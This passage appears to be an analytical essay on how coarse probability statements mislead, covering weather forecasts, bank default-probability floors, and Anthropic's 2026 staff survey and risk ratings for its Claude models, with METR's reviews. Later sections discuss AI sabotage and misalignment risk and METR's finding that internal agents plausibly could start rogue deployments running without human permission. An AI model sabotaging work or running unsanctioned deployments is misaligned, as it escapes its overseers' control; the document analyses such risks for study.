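According to Bickel and colleagues, The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed people would take this to mean that the forecaster had no idea. That interpretation is wrong when it usually stays dry. It rained in only about 21% of the forecast periods, so a 50% forecast means that rain is more than twice as likely as usual.

The gap at 50% was widest in the long-range forecasts. The table shows how often the channel used each value in the first study.

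| Forecast for | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the same day | 799 | 909 | 602 |
| 8 days ahead | 1,255 | 95 | 4,082 |
| 9 days ahead | 1,348 | 105 | 2,306 |

Meteorologists rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, so these forecasts came almost directly from the channel's computer systems. Their Brier score was worse than if they had stated the long-run frequency of rain every time.

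Avoiding 50% probably caused only a small part of that damage. Stating 60% when one believes 50% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. But nine days ahead, it rained at most 32% of the time after any of the channel's forecasts, including 60%, and stating 60% when the right number is 32% adds 0.078. The main problem, which allowing 50% would not have fixed, was that the systems made confident forecasts without the information to support them.

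Bickel and Kim suggested a different limit, with the channel forecasting in steps of 5% from 5% to 95%, because a single wet day is enough to show that forecasts of 0% are not perfectly calibrated. But a 5% floor would often overstate the chance of rain in dry places. The figures in the later study imply that rain fell in only about 5–6% of warm-season forecast periods in California and Nevada, so the chance must have been well below 5% in many of those periods.

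The channel could have discovered its same-day error quickly. If it rains 5.5% of the time after forecasts of 20%, about 30 independent forecasts make the difference fairly clear. Yet the error persisted through more than a year of forecasts. Daily outcomes improve calibration only if somebody compares them with the forecasts and can change the software.

### How a default probability sets a bank's capital

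A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for the minimum capital banks must hold. Under its Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use a standard approach with fixed requirements or, with its supervisor's approval, its own risk models. The standard approach required €8 of capital for an unsecured loan of €100 to a typical company. Under the model-based approach, the amount depended on the bank's estimate of how likely the borrower was to default within a year.

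Basel II also set a floor of 0.03% for the default probabilities of companies and banks. The table shows the required capital for an unsecured loan of €100 to a large company, calculated with the Basel II formula and its standard assumptions about losses and maturity.

| Default probability in the formula | Required capital |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% (if there were no floor) | €0.60 |
| 0.03% | €1.20 |
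| 0.05% | €1.70 |
| 0.38% | €5.20 |
| 0.53% | €6.10 |

The capital requirement rises fastest at the bottom of the scale, so a floor has the most effect there, where a small reduction in the estimate saves a lot of capital. The floor applies only to the number that goes into the formula, so a bank can still believe a lower one and record it for its own purposes. A supervisor who knows the rule will not mistake 0.03% for the bank's actual estimate. The floor is the same however much data the bank has, unlike the British nuclear limits, which engineers can challenge with a strong enough case.

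The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms raised the floor for companies and banks to 0.05%. The European Union has applied the higher floor since January 2025, while US agencies proposed another package of capital rules in March 2026, according to a law firm's article on Columbia Law School's blog.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

A bank's risk estimates may be too low because it misjudged the risk honestly or because it wanted to hold less capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, separated the two explanations by using the gradual introduction of Basel II in Germany. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, which could take years. Meanwhile, the bank had to estimate default probabilities for all its portfolios, but the estimates affected its capital requirements only for portfolios whose models supervisors had already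 approved.

Many companies borrowed from several banks at once. One bank might hold its loan in an approved portfolio, where a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold, while another held its loan in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. Behn and colleagues found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22–29% lower when they affected capital. For a company with the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting for this would raise the required capital by 12.5–17.5%.

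They also compared the estimates with actual defaults between 2008 and 2012, using about 297,000 yearly loan observations from the 45 German banks that had chosen the model-based approach.

| Did the estimate affect capital? | Average estimate | Actual default rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Yes | 1.8% | 2.6% |

On average, the estimates that affected capital requirements were too low, while the others were slightly too high. The difference persisted through the recession and the recovery. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more, if the formula had used actual default rates for the unsecured part of the approved loans.

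The lowest estimates had the largest relative errors. Among the quarter of approved loans with the lowest stated risk, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Among the quarter with the highest stated risk, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. This is the pattern to expect if banks respond to the formula, which rewards lowering an estimate most when the estimate is already low.

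But incentives probably did not produce the whole ninefold gap. A bank that understates a risk of 0.53% by 29% still reports 0.38%. Sorting loans by their estimates also puts loans whose risk a bank has honestly underestimated into the lowest group, so actual defaults there would exceed the estimates even if no bank gained from understating risk. The comparison of loans to the same company avoids this problem and is better evidence of the capital rule's effect.

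### Did the banks know?

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the risk. The banks charged an average of 8.8% on the approved loans and 7.9% on the others. The difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company. The German credit register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred the rates from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample.

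Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the banks' estimates for existing borrowers once a portfolio was approved, and point out that a systematic reduction would have attracted the supervisor's attention. In approved portfolios, however, the banks underestimated defaults more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

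A more innocent explanation is that each bank won business from the companies its own model rated most favorably. If five banks assess a company and the most optimistic one makes the loan, only the lowest of the five risk estimates enters the register. Behn and colleagues accept that this may also have happened, but think the interest rates suggest the banks knew their reports were too low. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. Either way, the banks had less capital to absorb losses than the regulators had intended.

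### Banks that are short of capital

A bank close to its minimum capital requirement has more to gain from a low estimate of default risk. Behn and colleagues found that banks with less capital estimated lower default probabilities for approved loans to the same company in the same year. Two American studies looked for the same kind of bias in loans that several banks had made jointly.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risks for these shared loans. Their estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that the estimates contained less information. The working paper, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, reports that banks' estimates of default probability differed by as much as 1 percentage point across whole portfolios. The effect of low capital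 was greater for large, risky and opaque loans. A bank's estimates for such loans would normally be far above 0.05%, so a floor at that level would have little effect on them.

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks' estimates for the same loans differed substantially, but that only a few banks were systematically above or below the others. Some of the disagreement may therefore be ordinary error that would exist without any capital rule. The evidence does not show that every bank shades its estimates.

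*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines the "value at risk" that banks report for their trading. In this study, it is the loss a bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. The probability is fixed and the bank states the amount, so a floor on probabilities does not apply. Reporting a lower amount reduces the capital the bank needs, but if the amount is too low, losses will exceed it too often.

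A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should exceed its stated loss 0.63 times per quarter on average. The sample covered 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks.

| Years | Average number of days per quarter on which losses exceeded the stated amount |
| --- | --- |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| All years | 0.54 |

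The banks overstated their risk in quiet years and greatly understated it during the financial crisis, when accurate reports mattered most. Over the whole period, the reports still look well calibrated and even a little cautious.

The crisis surprised everyone, so the table alone doesn't show that anyone misreported. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the stated amount on 1.17 more days in the following quarter, an increase of about twice the overall quarterly average. The effect was stronger when the financial system was under stress and raising new capital was presumably expensive.

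A bank whose losses exceed the amount it reported on five or more days in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with four such days has a strong reason to be careful, while one with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Begley and colleagues found that banks just above this threshold had almost five times as many such days in the next quarter as banks just below it. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly between the fourth day and the fifth. The result fits the theory of reports that trigger decisions, in which people shade a number more when the penalty for a false report is smaller.

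### How much of this a floor can prevent

A floor of 0.05% limits understatement only for the safest borrowers. Suppose a bank believes that a company has a 0.06% chance of defaulting and wants to understate it by 29%, the upper figure from the German study. That would mean reporting 0.043%, but the bank has to report 0.05%, so the floor reduces the understatement to 17%. If the bank believes the chance is 0.5%, it can report 0.355%, which is well above the floor. On a loan of €100, this saves it about €0.90 of capital.

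A floor high enough to prevent most of the understatement would remove much of the information in the estimates. In the German data, a floor of 0.5% would have brought the lowest quarter of estimates close to the actual default rate for those loans. It would also have replaced every estimate in the next-lowest quarter, where companies defaulted more often. Half of the loans would then have had the same stated risk, and capital requirements would have given a bank no reason to prefer the safer borrowers among them.

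The 2017 reforms also limit how far a bank's own estimates can lower its capital requirement. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's total requirement can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would demand. For a bank that made only unsecured loans requiring €8 per €100 under the standard approach, the minimum would be €5.80. Estimates that would bring the requirement below that amount save the bank nothing, so it has less reason to understate risk. The limit doesn't reward accuracy, but it preserves more information than a high floor on the estimates would, because the bank can still report different probabilities for different borrowers and supervisors can compare them with later defaults.

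None of these studies isolates the effect of the floor on default probabilities. Behn and colleagues mention the stricter floor only as one of several later reforms, and the 0.03% floor applied throughout the years they studied, so they could not compare reports with and without it. Researchers could test the effect of the European increase to 0.05% in 2025 by checking whether banks changed their estimates for borrowers below the new floor, compared with borrowers just above it. But the EU changed other capital rules at the same time, which would make the result harder to interpret.

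Finding out whether the higher floor made reports more accurate would be harder still. If defaults were independent, distinguishing a default rate of 0.03% from one of 0.05% with reasonable confidence would require observing about 40,000 borrowers for a year, whereas detecting The Weather Channel's error would require about 30 forecasts. The number of borrowers needed would actually be higher because defaults cluster in recessions.

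## An AI capability survey whose lowest answer was "under 50%"

Supervisors can eventually compare a bank's risk estimates with actual defaults, but a company judging whether a new AI model could do a researcher's job has no such record and may have to rely on its staff's opinions. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic surveyed its staff on this question for its model Claude Opus 4.6, using a form whose lowest answer covered every probability from 0% to just under 50%.

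Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, had a threshold for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had previously relied on automated tests, because failing them showed that a model could not do the job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work. On a set of research tasks it scored 0.61, and only a score below 0.60 would have ruled the ability out. Anthropic therefore based its decision about whether the model had reached the threshold "primarily" on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to the *System Card* (2026), the safety document published at the model's release.

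### From five dissenters to none

Anthropic asked 16 people whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it work). The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted all five again.

| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
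| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic checked these answers because several of the five respondents had given others that seemed to conflict with them, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic expects such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future".

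Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, says that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The survey description beside the sentence about participants includes the words "with over 50% probability", so a careful reader can work out that "none" means nobody put the chance above 50%. A summary in the system card leaves those words out and reports that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into a replacement. Fifteen participants had answered "under 50%", which only sets an upper limit on their estimates, but the summary makes it look as if they thought it couldn't be done.

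### Why sixteen such answers can't support "very low"

The table shows what the 16 people would answer if they all held the same belief, both on Anthropic's form and on a form with an extra option for chances below 1%.

| Everyone's belief | Anthropic's form | Form with a "below 1%" option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 16 × "under 50%" | 16 × "below 1%" |
| 5% | 16 × "under 50%" | 16 × "1% to 50%" |
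| 45% | 16 × "under 50%" | 16 × "1% to 50%" |

Anthropic's form gives the same result in all three cases, so the result is not evidence for one over another. Asking more people would not help, because 1,600 people whose estimate is 45% would all choose "under 50%".

The 16 answers together don't necessarily show more than one does, because all 16 people were judging the same model. Sixteen fair coins all land tails only once in 65,536 tries, but the chance that a model can do something doesn't shrink when more people are asked about it. The questions did differ slightly, since each person answered for their own area of work. If everyone believed 45% and those beliefs were calibrated, one would expect the model to be able to replace an entry-level researcher in about seven of the 16 areas.

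The survey was also about whether the model could replace entry-level researchers, which would not be enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance if the model can replace them and no chance otherwise. If the chance that it can replace them is 0.1%, the risk of catastrophe is 0.001%. If it is 49%, the risk is about 0.5%. For the risk to be below 0.1% in the second case, a model with this ability would need to have less than about a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The survey answers provide no evidence for this, though it may be true because the danger Anthropic describes comes mainly from automating nearly all research, not just entry-level work.

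A form with a dividing line at 50% suits a decision that changes at 50%. Anthropic designed the survey mainly to help its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and "more likely than not" is a defensible standard for that. Little depended on the answer, because crossing the threshold would have required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic was unsure enough about the threshold that it published a report on sabotage risks anyway, on February 10. The same answers are much weaker evidence for a rating of "very low", which Anthropic also used them to support, because that rating depends on differences far below 50%.

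### METR's objections

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it is serious enough to overturn it. METR found no critical issues. It published two versions of the review, and the second leaves out two issues that METR expected Anthropic to correct.

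| Issue with the survey | METR's rating |
| --- | --- |
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | significant |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their own work badly | significant |
| Anthropic counted a person who never directly answered | significant (first version only) |
| Anthropic followed up only with the five who gave higher answers | minor |
| The wording may have encouraged low answers | minor |
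| Only 16 people responded | minor |
| The Risk Report left out the word "modest" | minor (first version only) |

The wording problem begins with the title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", which names a stricter level of safeguards, ASL-4. Staff read in the first line that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" that level, and the table containing the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the purpose but suspected that the label could anchor people to low answers. Employees may also have a stake in the answer if they know it could bring stricter rules for their company's main product. There is no direct evidence that this changed anyone's answer, and five people did at first give the answer that could have led to stricter rules.

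A follow-up with only those five could lower the number of high answers but could not raise it. If some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16, or by choosing whom to contact regardless of how they answered this question. METR also pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

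Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said the threshold was not met. Anthropic had counted this person among those who did not believe it was met, reasoning that they were "clearly answering something different". That may be a fair reading of the original answer, but it justifies discarding the answer, not reversing it. METR described Anthropic's approach as counting a missing response as a negative one. It suggested reporting instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

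The small sample limits what the survey can show about opinion within the company. If the 16 people had been a random sample and none had thought replacement likely, up to about 17% of all technical staff could still have thought so (the upper limit at 95% confidence). But Anthropic chose them to include people from general research and maintenance roles, because earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. It acknowledged the drawback that people who use a model less know less about what it can do. METR was especially skeptical that staff who had barely used a model could judge the most it could do with better tools.

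The survey question was about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but the Risk Report omitted the word "modest", which also affects the meaning. A respondent might think that modest improvements would probably not be enough but that large ones would. The system card contains a hint of this, since some respondents felt that Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

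METR also had two objections to the wider argument. First, Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for dangerous automation in other fields, such as weapons development, but did not explicitly argue that AI research would be automated first. Second, AI progress could speed up dramatically before full automation, for example if models ran and analyzed all the experiments while humans still chose the direction. In that case, even a confident "no" to the survey question would not rule out the danger.

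### A lower option or a free percentage

METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also advised Anthropic to survey more people, use more neutral wording, and report what access participants had to the model and for how long.

The extra option would distinguish a belief of 0.1% from one of 45%, but not 2% from 45%. Free percentages would distinguish all three. Neither change would make people better at judging the model, so fifteen answers of "0.5%" could still all be bad guesses. The new option could also pull answers down, as buttons that included "<1%" may have done in AI Impacts' informal poll. A company could check for this by giving each version of the form to half its staff, though it would need far more than 16 people.

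If Anthropic had offered the lower option, it would have learned something either way. Fifteen answers below 1% would have been real, if imperfect, support for its conclusion. If most people had chosen the range from 1% to 50%, the Risk Report would have needed other evidence.

### Why METR still agreed that the risk was very low

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but disagreed that the Risk Report had shown this. METR relied heavily on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Based on the Risk Report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

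METR had no reason to believe that the follow-up conversations had strongly pressured anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. Apart from the miscounted answer, it considered Anthropic's account of the evidence clear and generally consistent with the unpublished material. Some of that material, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, was meaningful further evidence that the risk was low.

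The system card, too, was more candid than the one-sentence summary. In it, Anthropic gave all 16 people's first answers, called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and said the model was in a "gray zone". Anthropic had also found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it was published without redactions. METR hopes that in future Anthropic will only have the right to make redactions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the Risk Report to mention the respondent who never directly answered and to restore the word "modest". These corrections would describe the survey more accurately, but they could not recover the fifteen people's exact estimates below 50%.

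### What happened to the survey

Anthropic repeated the survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card came out in April 2026. That was after METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections but before the review was public. Of the 18 people Anthropic surveyed this time, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had before, but did not hold one.

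The initial answers were almost the same for both models, at 31% and 28%, so the follow-up accounts for the apparent jump in the published totals from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18. Both samples are too small to show a modest change, and "likely" doesn't mean quite the same as "a 50% chance". Anthropic's short account of the second survey doesn't list the answer options, so readers can't tell whether the other 13 people could choose anything lower than "under 50%".

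Anthropic called the results "consistent with" the model not being a drop-in replacement. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos the System Card* (2026) that this was obviously true but addressed the wrong question. A survey result is evidence against an ability only if that result would be less likely if the model had the ability, and Anthropic did not try to show this.

The survey mattered less by then. Anthropic had changed the threshold to being able to replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerating AI progress, such as by doubling its pace. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview fell short mainly because of daily experience using the model, which the Responsible Scaling Officer weighed in a qualitative judgment. Anthropic admitted that, for this judgment, it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible" to outsiders.

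By July, Anthropic's published case no longer included a staff survey on replacing researchers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on the same two grounds as its assessment of Claude Mythos 5: staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing them, and internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Using such measures broadly follows METR's advice to track those that could give earlier warning, but Anthropic publishes only part of the data. The staff impressions come with no probabilities, not even a coarse "under 50%", so a reader cannot tell whether staff thought the chance of replacement was 1% or 40%.

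Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes the report as having "noticeably less conviction" about its low rating for automated research. Outside reviewers can find problems that readers of such a report cannot. METR, for example, learned of the missing answer from its correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

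## How AI risk reports and thresholds state probability

The staff survey was one input to a rating of "very low", which is itself a coarse way to report a probability. AI developers and the groups that review them mostly describe the chance of catastrophe with words such as "low", "unlikely" or "plausible". Readers of AI risk reports usually have to guess where "very low" ends and "low" begins, whereas US intelligence analysts use a published table that defines terms such as "unlikely".

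### From "very low" to "low"

In the summary of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated four risks.

| Risk | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotage by AI models with access to important systems | very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | low, with substantial uncertainty |

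The summary gives no percentages for these phrases. Just below the table, Anthropic describes all four risks as "low", which removes the only distinction readers could draw between the risks.

The number in the sabotage chapter measures the size of the harm. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. This is a proportional increase, so it could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5% or from 10% to 15%, and the passage doesn't specify the starting likelihood.

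Six months later, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk from AI models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already used almost the same phrase as the February report for the summer 2025 models. The table lists the ratings in order.

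| Date | Models | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | those deployed in summer 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | low |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but still called it "very low". A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would fit that description, and a rise to 0.5% might too. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card first gave the June rating as "low", and Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on June 25 to match a later chapter. Someone who read only the summary could not have spotted the mistake, because "low" was just as believable.

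Anthropic's February and August ratings cover slightly different risks. The February definition of sabotage included "more innocent mistakes" that a model might make when the stakes are high. The August definition leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, as Mowshowitz points out in his commentary. The rating went up even though the definition had become narrower in this respect.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's estimate changed. Mowshowitz quotes the August argument's conclusion that the risk is very low but that "we assess risk to be only low due to increased uncertainty". Uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a probability, as Ord and colleagues argued, and if Anthropic raised its estimate for that reason, "low" describes what it believed. But it may instead have kept its estimate and raised the rating one step as a precaution, which is closer to what a floor does. Readers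 who want to make their own allowance for error need to know which happened, because in the second case the rating already includes one.

The definitions Mowshowitz discusses from the August report sort misalignment into kinds, such as known and unknown, but none specifies what probability "unlikely" means.

### A rating built from other ratings

Anthropic reached its August rating through a chain of eight main claims, many with claims of their own beneath them. Misalignment risk is defined as the total catastrophic harm one should expect from misaligned behavior, after allowing for whatever the company's safeguards prevent. Anthropic splits the naturally arising part of this risk into types, and calculates each type as a product of

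the probability that it occurs × the expected harm if it does × the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The inputs to this calculation are given in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that the company doesn't know about. If they do, Anthropic thinks the harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. To multiply the two judgments, a reader needs a scale from another source that converts the words to numbers. The table uses two such scales and treats "somewhat likely" as "likely", which probably overstates how well the safeguards work.

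| Scale | "very unlikely" to occur | Safeguards fail if they are "likely" to work | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US intelligence | 5–20% | 20–45% | 1–9% |
| IPCC | 0–10% | 0–34% | 0–3.4% |

Not every hidden misalignment would lead to a catastrophe when safeguards fail, so the figures in the last column still have to be multiplied by the expected harm. If one case in ten led to a catastrophe, the range on the intelligence scale would be 0.1–0.9%. Few people would call a 0.9% chance of a global catastrophe "very low". Anthropic presumably has much smaller numbers in mind, but then it doesn't mean the same thing by "very unlikely" as intelligence analysts do.

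The words are also hard to combine when several arguments support the same claim. "Very unlikely" in this example rests on four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make hidden misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and an analysis of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each argument alone would lower the probability from 50% to 25%, which divides the odds by three. Four independent arguments would then lower the odds to 1 to 81, or a probability of 1.2%. But all four assume that the models can't hide much from the people who test and monitor them, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if this assumption did. If the arguments fail together, four of them lower the probability little more than one does, and it could stay much closer to 25%.

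Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the claim about safeguards. A pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about has by definition escaped its checks, so he doubts that the company would be likely to prevent the harm. He adds that Anthropic says only "somewhat likely", "which is not that likely". He accepts the formula as true but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

Adding risks is easier, because a total can't be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model as "low". Mowshowitz notes that the total therefore can't be "very low", whatever the other claims establish. He would have rated the overall risk "low" anyway, because the whole argument might be wrong.

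### What "plausibly" tells a reader

Outside evaluators also state probability in words. In early 2026 METR studied whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concludes that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

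The US intelligence scale does not include "plausibly". The word resembles "serious possibility" in Sherman Kent's 1951 estimate, a phrase his colleagues took to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Here it also applies to three conditions at once. If means, motive and opportunity each had an independent 50% chance of being present, the probability of all three would be 12.5%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 0.1%. A reader could reasonably call either set of conditions plausible.

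The second half of METR's conclusion has no qualifier, so read literally it puts the chance of highly robust rogue deployments at zero. METR can hardly have been that certain. Readers can tell that the first half is uncertain, though not how uncertain, and may not notice that the second half is uncertain too.

METR's finding is about what the agents could have done, so even an exact probability would not have been the probability of a catastrophe. "Plausibly" may also be enough for some decisions. A company that adds monitoring whenever it can't rule out a rogue deployment can act on that word, but a company that acts only when a rogue deployment is more likely than not would need to know whether the probability is above 50%.

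The same word caused a more practical problem in November, when METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't tell whether METR thinks the models had probably crossed it, because "plausible" could mean 20% or 60%.

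### When two parties agree on a word

When risk is stated in words, agreement can be as hard to interpret as disagreement. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". If Anthropic meant 0.01% and METR meant 1%, their estimates differed by a factor of 100, and neither they nor their readers could have told from the phrase.

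That factor can change what a company should do. A developer might rightly release a model at a risk of 0.01% but delay it at 1%, just as the firm's safeguard was worth buying only above 0.2%. In February, Anthropic judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" and gave low risk as a reason. Anyone repeating that test needs to know whether the company believes the risk is closer to 0.01% or 1%.

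METR tells readers far more about its access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and its comments didn't change their conclusions. For the November review, METR also saw extensive unpublished data. These disclosures help a reader decide how much weight to give an endorsement, but they don't show how large a risk the reviewers have endorsed.

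### Thresholds without probabilities

A developer's safety framework sets out what the company will do when its models reach certain levels of danger. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management practice. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the gaps they found in almost every framework was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, a number for the highest risk the company will accept.

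Most frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do instead of for the probability of harm. Developers can test for capabilities, but nobody can test for a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The test results are often precise. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Readers can't convert these scores into probabilities of harm. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its view of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

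The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers state probability in words or numbers. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. These estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a grid with entries such as "unlikely", and percentage ranges. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, but the tiers need not include a probability. A developer could therefore report only "very low" and meet the code's rules on format, though it would still have to use sound methods to reach that estimate.

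California's frontier AI law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It sets no numerical threshold for likelihood and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Anthropic's February report used "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that includes existential threats, and left statutory definitions to other documents. A "low" risk of 51 deaths is more acceptable than a "low" risk of human extinction, so a rating means little unless the reader knows which harm it refers to.

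Developers could avoid part of this problem by setting a common threshold in expected harm, which is probability times severity. Suppose they all agreed that no model may cause more than 100 expected deaths a year. The table shows the highest probability they could then accept for harms of different sizes, if each were the only risk from the model.

| Deaths if it happens | Highest acceptable probability per year |
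| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.01% |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 80 million |

A limit of 100 expected deaths would be the same for every company, regardless of how it tests its models. But nobody could apply it to a rating of "low". With a 1% floor on stated probabilities, any model with a stated chance of causing a million deaths would exceed the limit at least a hundredfold, so the limit would be useless for the largest harms. Without the floor, few people could defend an estimate as low as 1 in 80 million, for the reasons Ord and colleagues gave about particle colliders. It must also be clear whether the limit applies to one model or to the whole industry, since ten models at the limit would add up to 1,000 expected deaths.

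Anthropic's February report is meant to assess both the risk that the company's systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices, but its summary table has only one rating for each threat.

### Why published numbers look so much higher

People who give numbers for the chance of an AI catastrophe often give large ones. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic put the chance at more than 10%, according to CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The table lists this estimate alongside Anthropic's rating and results from the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's 2022 tournament had separate questions about AI, and its survey of the public used two answer formats.

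| Who answered | Event | Answer |
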